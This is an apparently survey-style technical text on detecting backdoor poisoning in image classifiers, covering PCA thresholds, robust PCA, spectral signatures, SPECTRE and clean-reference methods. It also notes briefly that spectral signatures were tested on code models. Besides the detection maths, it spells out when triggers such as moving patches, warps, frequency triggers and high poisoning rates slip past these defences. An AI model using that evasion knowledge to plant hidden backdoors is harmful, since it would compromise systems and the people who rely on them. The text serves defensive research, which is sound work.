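Random matrix theory gives an exact answer to a simpler version of the problem. Suppose every image were pure white noise, with the same variance in every direction, except that one direction had 1+β times that variance. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, describe a threshold that Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered in 2005. For large data sets with n images of d values each, the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix stands apart from the rest only if

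β > √(d/n)

Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue gives no information about whether the extra direction exists, and the top component is almost unrelated to that direction. For d = 3,072 and n = 5,250, the threshold is about 0.765.

The threshold exists because a finite sample makes some directions look more variable than they are. In pure noise of variance 1, with these values of d and n, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + 0.765)² = 3.1. A weak trigger can't be distinguished from these accidental variations.

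The white square would easily pass the test if photographs were white noise with the same variance per pixel. Its β would be 0.31/0.0625, or about 4.9, and fewer than 40 stamped images would be enough to exceed the threshold. The main obstacle is therefore the correlation between pixels, which concentrates natural variance in smooth patterns.

Subtracting the leading components only partly removes this obstacle. Under the power law for CIFAR-10, the variance still falls by a factor of about 50 between the 11th component and the 200th, so no single noise level describes the residual. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* describes image spectra as a continuous hierarchy, without a clear gap between noise and signal. It also notes that individual pixels have similar variances across the image, so a map of pixel variances can look uniform even when the covariance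 is far from white. A defender who applied the threshold with one noise level estimated for the whole residual would flag many ordinary components.

Image residuals also differ from the Gaussian noise in the theorem, since most are small but a few, at edges, are large. So 0.765 is a rough guide to how much data the method needs, and a component above it could still be ordinary picture content. Whitening rescales the data so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction, which brings it closer to the theorem's assumptions.

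### Using the small size of a trigger

PCA fits patterns over all 3,072 values, although the white square changes only 27. Perry and colleagues show that when the unusual direction is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero, other tests can sometimes detect it below the PCA threshold.

Berthet and Rigollet (2013) analyse one such test in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*. It computes the largest eigenvalue of the k×k covariance matrix for every set of k values and takes the maximum. In white noise, the weakest detectable β is of order √(k log(d/k)/n). For k = 27, this is about 0.16, roughly a fifth of the PCA threshold.

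This comparison leaves out constant factors. With the constants that Berthet and Rigollet prove, and a 5% chance of each kind of error, the guarantee holds only from a β of about 1.1. This is above the threshold for ordinary PCA, so the theory predicts an advantage for large problems but doesn't establish one for this class of birds.

Searching every set of 27 values is also impractical. The exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Berthet and Rigollet offer a faster approximation with a weaker guarantee, and give evidence that fast methods of its kind cannot do much better.

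A defender looking for a patch can avoid most of this search because the patch's pixels are adjacent. A 3×3 window has only 900 possible positions in a 32×32 image. For each position, the defender can compute the largest eigenvalue of a 27×27 covariance matrix and compare it with the eigenvalues for nearby windows. In the running example, the natural variance of up to 1.7 would rise to about 1.9. The increase is 13% instead of 18% because the stamp also hides the natural variation beneath it in 250 images. The standard error of a variance estimated from 5,250 images is about 2% for Gaussian data, so a 13% increase could be visible if natural variance changes smoothly across the picture.

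The window test depends on a guess about the trigger's size and shape. A 3×3 window would catch only part of a long thin line and would poorly match faint noise over the whole image. Borders and watermarks could also produce unusual windows.

Even if the defender finds the right window, some images may remain hard to classify. A solid white stamp is easy to check because the same 27 values appear in every poisoned image. If the attacker instead adds 0.5 to each underlying pixel value, the poisoned images' scores along the pattern rise by √6.75, or about 2.6, while clean images' scores have a standard deviation of up to 1.3. With a standard deviation of 1.3, a cutoff halfway between the two groups would wrongly flag about 16% of clean birds, or 800 images.

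### Why robust PCA can misplace a fixed patch

Robust PCA seems well suited to the problem because it separates a matrix M into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009), Candès, Li and colleagues do this by minimising

‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁, with L + S = M

Here ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries in S. The weight λ is one over the square root of the matrix's longer side. In surveillance video, L captures the static background, and S captures the people and cars moving in front of it. A defender might hope to find the birds in L and the triggers in S.

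Candès and colleagues prove that the separation is exact under certain conditions. The components of L must be spread out rather than confined to a few entries, and the nonzero entries of S must lie at random positions. They warn that a sparse matrix whose nonzero entries fill only a few columns can also be low-rank. A fixed patch creates this problem. It changes the same 27 columns in 250 rows, or 6,750 of 16 million entries, so the matrix of changes is very sparse. But every changed row contains the same pattern, so the matrix also has rank one.

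The patch by itself has a smaller penalty in L than in S. As a low-rank matrix, it has one nonzero singular value, 0.5 × √6,750, so its penalty is about 41. As a sparse matrix, it has 6,750 entries of 0.5, so its penalty is 3,375/√5,250, or about 47. The method would therefore tend to put the white square into L, along with the birds, and a defender who inspected only S could miss it.

With fewer than about 193 stamped images, the low-rank description has a larger penalty than the sparse one, so the square tends to go into S instead. Adding poisoned images can therefore make the trigger harder to find in S. In real data, interactions with the birds' own components could move this threshold.

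*Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), a review of these methods, adds that a unique separation is guaranteed only if each pixel is corrupted in less than 1/r of the images, where r is the rank of L. The square corrupts its pixels in one image out of 21, so the guarantee fails if the ordinary pictures need 21 components or more. A varied class of photographs probably needs more. The defender could still examine both L and S for a localised pattern, but the split does not identify the trigger automatically.

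### Moving patches and warps

A patch that changes position fits the sparse part of robust PCA, S, better than a fixed patch does, because its entries are not always in the same columns. However, the bird photographs do not share a fixed background as video frames do, so S would also contain beaks, branches and other sharp details.

The class mean is almost useless for detecting a trigger whose position varies between images. If the white square is equally likely to appear anywhere, it covers any given pixel in at most 1% of the poisoned images, so it raises that pixel's average by only about 0.0002, compared with a standard error of 0.0035.

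PCA loses the signal for the same reason. The square still adds about 0.3 to the total variance, but spreads it over many directions. The largest share, less than 0.003, goes to overall brightness and is about a hundredth of what a fixed square adds along its own direction. The other directions are also waves across the whole image, so none looks like a 3×3 square.

Ke (2016), in *Detecting Rare and Weak Spikes in Large Covariance Matrices*, studies a similar situation in white noise, where many directions each have slightly too much variance. In some cases a test of the top eigenvalue has almost no power, while a test that sums all the eigenvalues succeeds. To use the sum test, a defender must know the total variance of clean data. In the bird class, the moving square changes the total variance of 192 by less than 0.2%, and a defender is unlikely to know the clean total that accurately.

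Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, tested PCA on a trigger whose position varied between images. They poisoned a third of the images in the target class by placing a yellow-green 3×3 sticker at random within a 10×15-pixel area near the centre of 32×32 traffic-sign images. After reducing the raw pixels with PCA and splitting the images into two clusters, they found 51.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 28% of the clean ones. Accuracy was 65.5%, slightly worse than flagging nothing. They did not repeat this raw-pixel test with a fixed sticker, so the result does not show how much of the failure was due to the varying position.

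A warp causes a different problem, because the change depends on the picture. If the warp shifts the content at position p by a small displacement u(p), the change in brightness is approximately

∇x(p) · u(p)

where ∇x(p) is the image's gradient, the rate at which brightness changes across the picture. Moving an edge brightens a pixel in one photograph and darkens it in another, depending on which side of the edge is lighter. Across a class, these changes largely cancel.

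The warp's remaining effect on the class mean is roughly that of warping the average image, which is already smooth. If the average image's brightness changes by 0.01 from one pixel to the next and the warp moves the content by half a pixel, the class mean changes by 0.005 when every image is warped and by about 0.0002 when one image in 21 is. The warp also has no fixed pattern δ that could form its own component. It slightly alters the relationships between neighbouring pixels, but those relationships already vary widely between photographs.

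## Spectral signatures in network features

A network that has learned the backdoor gives the same label to warped images, or to images with a moving patch, even though their pixels have little in common. It must therefore respond to them similarly at some point between input and output. Tran and colleagues look for this shared response in the network's features and call the trace that poisoned images leave there a spectral signature.

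### Why training amplifies the trigger

To recognise an ordinary bird, a network has to combine weak clues such as wings, beaks and branches. The white square in the running example is a far more reliable clue, since almost every training image that contains it is labelled "bird". Training strengthens whatever features reduce the network's errors, so the network learns to respond strongly to the square even though it covers only nine pixels.

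The output layer computes a score w_c · f for each class c, where f is the image's feature vector and w_c is a list of learned weights. For the network to classify an aeroplane as a bird, its response to the square must change f enough to make the bird score exceed the aeroplane score, despite everything else in the picture. In pixel space, the square moves an image by a distance of only 2.6, while a typical bird photograph lies about 14 from the class average.

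This explains why stamped aeroplanes move away from other aeroplanes, but not why they stay apart from real birds, which have the same label. The network uses different evidence to assign that label in each case, and the layers before the output usually still reflect the difference, although training does not require them to.

Some triggers are also harder to learn than ordinary features. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with patch and warp triggers. When all poisoned images had the same target label, the attack success rate quickly approached 100%. It rose more slowly than ordinary accuracy when the triggered images of each class had the label of the next class. In that case, the network must recognise both the trigger and the object to predict the label.

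### The algorithm

The method of Tran and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. For each class, pass its n images through the network and record the feature vector R(xᵢ), a list of d numbers, at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the class's average feature vector R̄ from each one, and stack the results as the rows of an n × d matrix.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the direction in which the class's features vary most.
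5. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the 1.5ε images with the highest scores from each class, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Images in a small group that differs from the rest of the class get high scores. If one bird image in 21 is poisoned, the poisoned images' average is 20 times as far from the class average as the clean images' average is. Squaring the distances raises this ratio to 400, although the spread within each group makes the difference less clear.

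The defender does not know the target class, so the algorithm removes images from all ten. With ε = 250, it removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean images.

### The separation lemma

The guarantee of Tran and colleagues, which no trigger could meet in the raw pixels of the running example, applies to features in the same form. Let D be the distribution of clean features in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W. In the lemma, ε is the poisoned fraction of the class rather than a number of images, and it must be below one half. As before, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

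‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If this condition holds, there is a cutoff t such that less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie further than t from the class mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images lie closer. For ε = 0.05, the clean and poisoned means must be at least about 11σ apart (a squared distance of 120σ²).

The proof begins by showing that v points roughly from one mean to the other. Write Δ for μ_D − μ_W. As with pixels, mixing the two groups adds a variance of ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ. No direction has more variance than v, so

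ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ variance along v ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)²

Combining this with the condition gives

(v·Δ)² ≥ [1 − 1/(6(1−ε))] ‖Δ‖²

For ε = 0.05, v captures at least 82% of the squared distance, and the means are at least 9.95σ apart along v.

The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. For k = 4.47, that share is 5%. The clean mean is 0.50σ from the class mean, so at least 95% of clean images lie within 4.97σ of the class mean. The poisoned mean is 9.45σ away, so at least 95% of poisoned images lie beyond 4.98σ. The cutoff just fits between these two distances. At ε = 0.1 the ranges overlap even if v is exactly aligned with Δ, so the argument would need a constant larger than 6. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary.

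The lemma does not guarantee that removing the 375 highest-scoring images will eliminate most of the poisoned ones. Five per cent of the 5,000 clean birds is 250 images, as many as the attacker added. If those clean images had the highest scores, which the lemma allows, the removal would eliminate only 125 poisoned images. Real features are rarely so unfavourable.

The lemma also applies to whole distributions rather than samples. A finite-sample version requires a squared distance of at least 10σ²/ε and on the order of d log n/ε images. With 512 features and one image in 21 poisoned, that is about 92,000 images, ignoring an unspecified constant, while the bird class has only 5,250.

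### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet and eight pairs of source and target classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, each with a trigger shaped like a pixel, an X or an L, usually in a random position and colour.

In one experiment, aeroplane images labelled "bird", each with one altered pixel, raised the top singular value of the bird class's features from 1,194 to 1,613. The second singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Car images labelled "cat" had a larger effect, raising the cat class's top value from 1,017 to 1,884. Adding 500 ordinary images to a class of 5,000 would raise its singular values by about 5%.

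These figures allow a rough estimate of the amplification. The poisoned aeroplanes shifted the bird class's average feature vector by 6.2. If there were 500 of them, they made up one eleventh of the class, so the poisoned and clean means were about 68 apart, and this separation added about 384 to the variance. The largest variance among clean birds was 1,194²/5,000, or about 285. In the pixels of the running example, by contrast, the largest clean variance is more than 150 times what the square adds.

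A distance of 68 is about 4σ, but the lemma requires about 8σ when one eleventh of the class is poisoned. The scores still separated clearly, so the method can work even when the distance is far below what its guarantee requires.

The table gives results for some of the attacks. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data assigns the same triggered test images to the target class.

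| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean-data network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat, another trigger | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

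Of the 36 runs in the full results, 20 left no poisoned images. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of the clean-data network, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 92 to 93%. The 57 poisoned images left in the first row were too few to plant the backdoor again, so removal did not have to be complete. The largest number of poisoned images remained where the attack had been weakest. This fits the amplification argument, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger separates the features of poisoned and clean images less.

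With VGG, another type of network, 250 poisoned images often failed to plant the backdoor, so the researchers used 500. The method left at most 23 of them in the training set.

They also merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" to test whether more variation within a class would hide the poison. The method removed every poisoned car image labeled "pets". In the reverse attack, with poisoned pet images labeled as cars, it missed at most six.

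The paper uses the same ε for the attack and for the removal step, so the defender in these tests appears to know how many images are poisoned.

### Choosing a layer

Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked for detecting poisoned images. They report results for the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers, because filtering on its features removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender cannot choose a layer this way without knowing which images are poisoned.

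The best layer also depends on the attack. Hou and colleagues plotted the features of 2,000 images at several depths, with 10% of the training set poisoned. For a patch attack that relabelled poisoned images from each class as the next class, clean and poisoned images separated more clearly in the middle layers than in the deeper ones. For a warping attack with the same labelling scheme, most layers showed no clear separation. Their method therefore collects unusual activations from every hidden layer.

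Even with a fixed layer and architecture, the separation between poisoned and clean images can vary with the network's random starting weights, as *Just Rotate it* (2022) reports for tests with a rotation as the trigger. A defender who trains only one network may therefore miss poisoned images that another run would expose.

### Choosing the number of directions

The top direction reveals the poison only if the poison adds more variance than ordinary differences between clean images, which it often does not at low poisoning rates. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tested the method against a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. It removed the backdoor completely with 512 or more poisoned images but failed with about 64 to 256. The attack could still succeed in this range, with 125 poisoned images giving an attack success rate of 63%.

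The defence even made the attack more successful in this range, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had better results with 250 images, so the limit depends on more than the number of images. Hayase and colleagues whiten the features before scoring to address this problem.

Some attacks leave two or three weaker directions instead of a single strong one. If the 384 units of variance in the bird experiment were split equally between two perpendicular directions, each would have about 192, less than the 285 along the leading clean direction. Hayase and colleagues report that the method removed 94% of the poison from a one-direction attack with 500 poisoned images, but missed most of the poison when the signal was split in two.

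A defender can instead use the first k singular vectors and add up the squared projections:

τᵢ = Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · vⱼ)²

Including more directions in the score can catch a trigger that appears in the fifth or tenth direction, but each extra direction also adds ordinary variation. When k equals the number of features, the score is the squared distance from the class mean. Tran and colleagues tried a similar measure, the length of the feature vector, and found considerable overlap between clean and poisoned images.

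Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, varied k, the number of directions used, for models that summarise Python functions. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate after removal and retraining averaged 97.8% for k of 1 to 3, and 10.8% for k of 10 to 50. With 5% or 10% poisoned, the smaller values of k did slightly better, but by less than the uncertainty in the averages. The results support using more directions at low poisoning rates much more strongly than they support using few at high rates. They come from code models, and image networks may behave differently.

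### Deciding how many images to remove

Guessing ε too low can leave poisoned images in the training set, and guessing too high discards clean images unnecessarily. In the running example, a defender who assumes 100 poisoned images removes 150 images from the bird class, so at least 100 of the 250 stamped aeroplanes remain. A defender who assumes 1,000 removes 1,500 images from each class, which is 30% of the training set.

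Le and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the poisoning rate, so they remove a fixed share of the data. The average attack success rate was 78.4% after removing 10% of the data and 67.3% after removing 15%. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better predictor of whether the backdoor survived retraining than the share of poisoned examples removed, which was a poor one.

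Another option is to set the cutoff from the spread of the scores. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) flags images whose projection onto v is more than κ standard deviations above the class average, as well as any that a clustering step picks out. The method is for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

However, the poison itself widens the spread. If a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, the average poisoned image cannot lie more than √((1−ε)/ε) standard deviations from the class average, however distinctive the trigger is. This limit is 4.5 when one image in 21 is poisoned but only 1.4 when a third are, so a cutoff of two standard deviations could miss nearly all the poison in the second case. Wehbi and colleagues also do not square the projection. Since the SVD can return either v or −v, a one-sided cutoff may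 select images from the wrong end of the class unless the software fixes the sign.

### When half of a class is poisoned

Poisoned images can become harder to detect as their share of the training set grows. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) reports how well the spectral score ranked CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a 3×3 square. It uses AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.934 with 1% of the whole training set poisoned, 0.811 with 5% and 0.545 with 10%. The attack success rate was above 90% in every case.

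Much of the drop from 0.934 to 0.811 comes from how Tamang combines the classes. He replaces each score with the image's rank within its class, so the highest-scoring images in a clean class rank as high as those in the target class. Even if every poisoned image outranked every clean one in the target class, the AUROCs would be only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The first two results are close to these limits.

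The third is a real failure. Tamang does not explain it, but it may come from the geometry of the score. Poisoning 10% of the whole set poisons half of the target class, so the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned averages. The two groups are equally far from it and differ only in which side they are on, which squaring removes. Unsquared projections might still separate the groups but would not show which one is poisoned. The lemma excludes this case because it requires ε to be less than one half.

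### What a feature direction leaves out

Because v is a direction in feature space and has no pixel coordinates, the defender gets a list of suspect images but no picture of the trigger. The trigger's position is lost partly through averaging. Each of the 512 numbers near the output of ResNet-18 is the average of one feature map over the whole image, so a white square in the corner and one in the centre can produce almost the same numbers. This helps detection, because patches in different positions can reinforce one another in the features even though they don't in the pixels.

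Earlier layers keep some information about position. Tamang used 8,192 numbers per image, 128 features for each cell of an 8×8 grid. A defender could arrange v on this grid and might see that a fixed patch affects one corner most. But the map would be coarse and would not show the patch's outline, because each cell responds to a much larger area than its own 4×4 pixels.

The trigger's shape is harder to recover because a network's layers are nonlinear and discard information, so many different pixel patterns can produce the same change in features. The direction v also mixes the trigger with everything else that distinguishes the two groups. In the running example, v may partly describe the difference between aeroplanes and birds, so 250 mislabelled aeroplanes without any stamp could also get high scores. The defender has to examine the pixels of the suspect images to find out what they have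 in common.

### Results against later attacks

Several later attacks produce poisoned images whose features lie much closer to those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test with 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the defence was given the target class and flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, but for one pair they included almost half of the poisoned images. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones.

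*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) tested the method on a trigger in the frequency coefficients, at a poisoning rate of 0.4%. The results varied widely between networks:

| Network | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 6% | 7.3% |
| ResNet34 | 45% | 6.3% |
| ResNet50 | 33% | 7.2% |

On DenseNet121, the method flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. It did better on the other two networks but still left more than half of the poisoned images in the training set.

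For the warp trigger, *WaNet* compares the scores of 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped images and finds the two groups completely inseparable. However, the attacker in that paper controls the training and adds correctly labeled images with random warps so that the network ignores other distortions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the case where a defender trains their own network on the poisoned data.

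Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that defenders should not rely on ordinary training to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They train a network on the suspect data together with randomly labelled clean images, which prevent it from learning the normal classes but still let it learn the trigger. They then flag the images that the network still classifies according to their given labels. This increases the contrast that spectral signatures depend on, but it requires a clean reference set, which may be as small as 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

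### A filter that starts from known triggers

*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* also applies the SVD to features, but it tries to disable the backdoor while the network is in use instead of cleaning the training set. The method subtracts the average clean activation from the activations of triggered images and computes the SVD of the differences. The first 18 right singular vectors form a matrix V. For each new image, the filter then replaces the activation h with

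h − 0.78 VVᵀh

This removes 78% of the activation's component in those 18 directions.

Against attacks with two to eight different triggers on CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the attack success rate from at least 94.2% to an average of 2.07%. Spectral signatures left a success rate between 12.4% and 18.2%, depending on the network. In a validation test with four triggers, the attack success rate was 50.25% after filtering one direction and 1.92% after filtering ten. Most of the backdoor's effect therefore lay beyond the first direction. Filtering 100 directions reduced ordinary accuracy to 57%.

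However, the defender receives images with the attacker's triggers in advance, which the paper calls a "near-oracle assumption". In another test, the defender had examples of only four of the eight trigger types, and the filter still reduced the attack success rate for the other four to 2.14%. All eight were part of the same attack and led to the same target class, so they may have shared directions in the features. Someone screening a training set for an unknown trigger would have no examples of it.

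## Removing ordinary variation before scoring

At low poisoning rates, the direction of greatest variance in a class's features often reflects natural variation instead of the trigger. In bird photographs, for example, it may separate images with open sky from those with dense foliage. Whitening equalizes this natural variation across directions, so any direction that still has extra variance is worth investigating.

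### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network represents each image in the enlarged bird class with two numbers. The first measures how much sky the image contains and has a variance of 100 among clean birds. The second measures the network's response to the white square and has a variance of 1. The 250 stamped images have the same spread as the clean ones, but their second number is 6 higher on average.

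Stamped images make up one in 21 images, so they add 1/21 × 20/21 × 36, or about 1.6, to the variance of the second number. This raises it to 2.6, still far below the first number's variance of 100. The top singular vector therefore points along the sky axis, and the scores rank stamped images no better than chance.

To whiten the data, the defender divides each number by its standard deviation among clean images, which is 10 for the first number and 1 for the second. The variances across all the images are then 1 and 2.6, so the top singular vector points along the response to the square. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, a cutoff three units from the class average flags about 249 of the 250 stamped images and about 19 of the 5,000 clean ones.

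Real features are correlated, so the defender uses the whole covariance matrix Σ of the clean images and their mean μ:

h̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here h is an image's feature vector and h̃ is the whitened version. Whitening is difficult because Σ must describe only clean images. If the defender computed Σ from all 5,250 images, both variances in the example would become 1 and no direction would stand out. The stamped images would still lie further from the average, but at this poisoning rate the shift could add at most 20 to their squared distance. With 100 features, the squared distances of clean images would average about 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the defender could easily miss a shift of that size.

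### Estimating clean variation from poisoned data

SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, estimates the clean mean and covariance from the poisoned class itself. It first projects the features onto their top k singular vectors. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each image had 4,096 features, so the full covariance matrix had more than eight million separate entries, too many to estimate from the 5,000 images in a class.

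The next step estimates the mean and covariance with a method from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). The method pairs the images and subtracts one image in each pair from the other, which cancels the unknown mean, then computes the covariance of the differences. It discards any extreme differences, then looks for a quadratic function of the features that varies more than it would in Gaussian data with the same covariance. It discards the pairs with extreme values of that function and repeats the process until the remaining data look consistent with a Gaussian. A similar filter then estimates the mean.

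For Gaussian data in which a fraction ε of the points are corrupt, the relative error of the estimated covariance is of order ε log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions k. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), this is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. But the guarantee requires on the order of k²/ε² images. For k = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is 160,000 images, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the theory does not guarantee that SPECTRE works on a class of 5,000 images.

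If k is too small, the projection may remove the direction that separates the poison, and if k is too large, it includes directions in which clean features are far from Gaussian. One attack with 500 poisoned images required a k of at most 55, while another with 31 required at least 85. Hayase and colleagues run the method for many values of k, whiten the data again using only the images each run keeps, and choose the k that gives the highest average outlier score. Across their attacks, this removed an average of 98.2% of the poison and never less than 87.1%. With k fixed at 100, the average was 86.8% and the lowest was 4%.

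They identify the target class in the same way, by choosing the class with the highest average score. This choice was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

### Quantum entropy scores

Once the data are whitened, the defender could score each image by its distance from the clean mean or by its position along the top direction. SPECTRE uses a compromise, the quantum entropy score:

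τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp[α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)]

Σ̃ is the average of h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ over all images in the class, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The formula is easier to read along the principal directions v₁, v₂, … of the whitened data, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …. The score is then a weighted average of the squared coordinates (h̃ᵢ · vⱼ)², with weights

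wⱼ = exp[α(λⱼ − 1) / (λ₁ − 1)]

At α = 0, all the weights are equal, and the score is the squared distance from the clean mean divided by k. As α approaches infinity, only the top direction counts, which gives the spectral signature score on whitened data. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, so the top direction has a weight of about 55, compared with 1 for a direction with the ordinary variance of 1. If only one direction is unusual, it receives 74% of the total weight when k is 20 and 36% when k is 100.

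The name comes from the original version by Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. Their weights maximise the variance the score captures plus an entropy term, which rewards spreading the weight over many directions. They found the score especially useful when the clean data had similar variance in every direction, or could be whitened, and there were several kinds of outliers.

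The table shows how many poisoned images remained after SPECTRE removed the highest-scoring images. In the two- and three-pixel attacks, different poisoned images have different altered pixels, which splits the signature.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Left at α = 0 | Left at α = 4 | Left at α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

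With 500 poisoned images, the distance score worked better than the top direction alone where the poison varied strongly in many directions and the top one was 36° from the line between the clean and poisoned means. With 62 images, only the top direction was useful, and the distance score diluted it with ordinary variation.

### SPECTRE at low poisoning rates

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, using trucks labelled "deer". Both methods removed 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, so the comparison assumes the defender knows that number.

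| Trigger | Poisoned images | Found by spectral signatures | Found by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence | After spectral signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 62 | 0 | 59 | 33.1% | 51.9% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 241 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Sinusoid | 500 | 19 | 493 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
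| Sinusoid | 62 | 0 | 62 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

Spectral signatures failed on the sinusoid even with 500 poisoned images, so the problem is not limited to very low poisoning rates. SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images when there were only 15, but those attacks almost never succeeded.

The robust covariance estimate accounts for much of the improvement. Of 125 images with a one-pixel trigger, the method found none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, and 124 when it used the robust covariance.

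The results were less consistent for other pairs of classes. Against one-pixel triggers, SPECTRE found at least 94% of the poisoned images in all nine additional pairs. Against the three-pixel attack from aeroplanes to trucks, it found 374 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time after retraining. Against the three-pixel attack from deer to cars, it found none of the 125 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned features before the layer they examine.

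Qi and colleagues independently tested SPECTRE against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, where it found between 77.8% and 100% of the poisoned images. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, it found at least 98% for four of nine attacks but none for another four, including the warp. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a network separates clean and poisoned features on each data set. Choosing the wrong target class could also be the cause, since it would leave all the poisoned images undetected.

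### Why a defender may need clean references

Robust statistics can identify an unusual minority of images, but those images are not necessarily poisoned. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to another image then made the trained network more likely to classify it as a cat. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in a network trained on the unaltered data. They argue that a detector cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

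SPECTRE assumes that poisoned images are a minority and that their features separate them from clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the network's predictions. A clean reference set is another way to define normal variation, and it can work even if most images in a class are poisoned.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang et al., 2019) uses clean images to estimate the ordinary variation directly. Its method, SCAn, treats an image's features as a class average plus variation, such as lighting or pose, that has the same distribution in every class. It then tests whether each class fits one group or a mixture of two. To separate two groups, it uses the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where S is the covariance of the variation and μ₁ and μ₂ are the group averages. This gives less weight to directions with a lot of ordinary variation.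 The assumption of a shared distribution is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less so for classes such as birds and lorries, which vary in different ways.

### Rebuilding an image from clean references

SCR, the method of Yang and colleagues, avoids a single covariance matrix and estimates separately what each image's features would look like without the trigger. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the features hᵢ of every image, along with the features gⱼ of the clean references in the same class. For each image, the method finds weights aᵢⱼ that minimise

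‖hᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ², with aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1

The weighted sum of references is a convex combination, which means a mixture with no negative amounts and a total weight of one. The λ term discourages the method from relying on only a few references. Subtracting the mixture leaves the residual

rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gⱼ

For a stamped aeroplane labelled "bird", the mixture might reproduce the sky using references that contain sky, but no reference contains the network's response to the white square, so that response stays in the residual.

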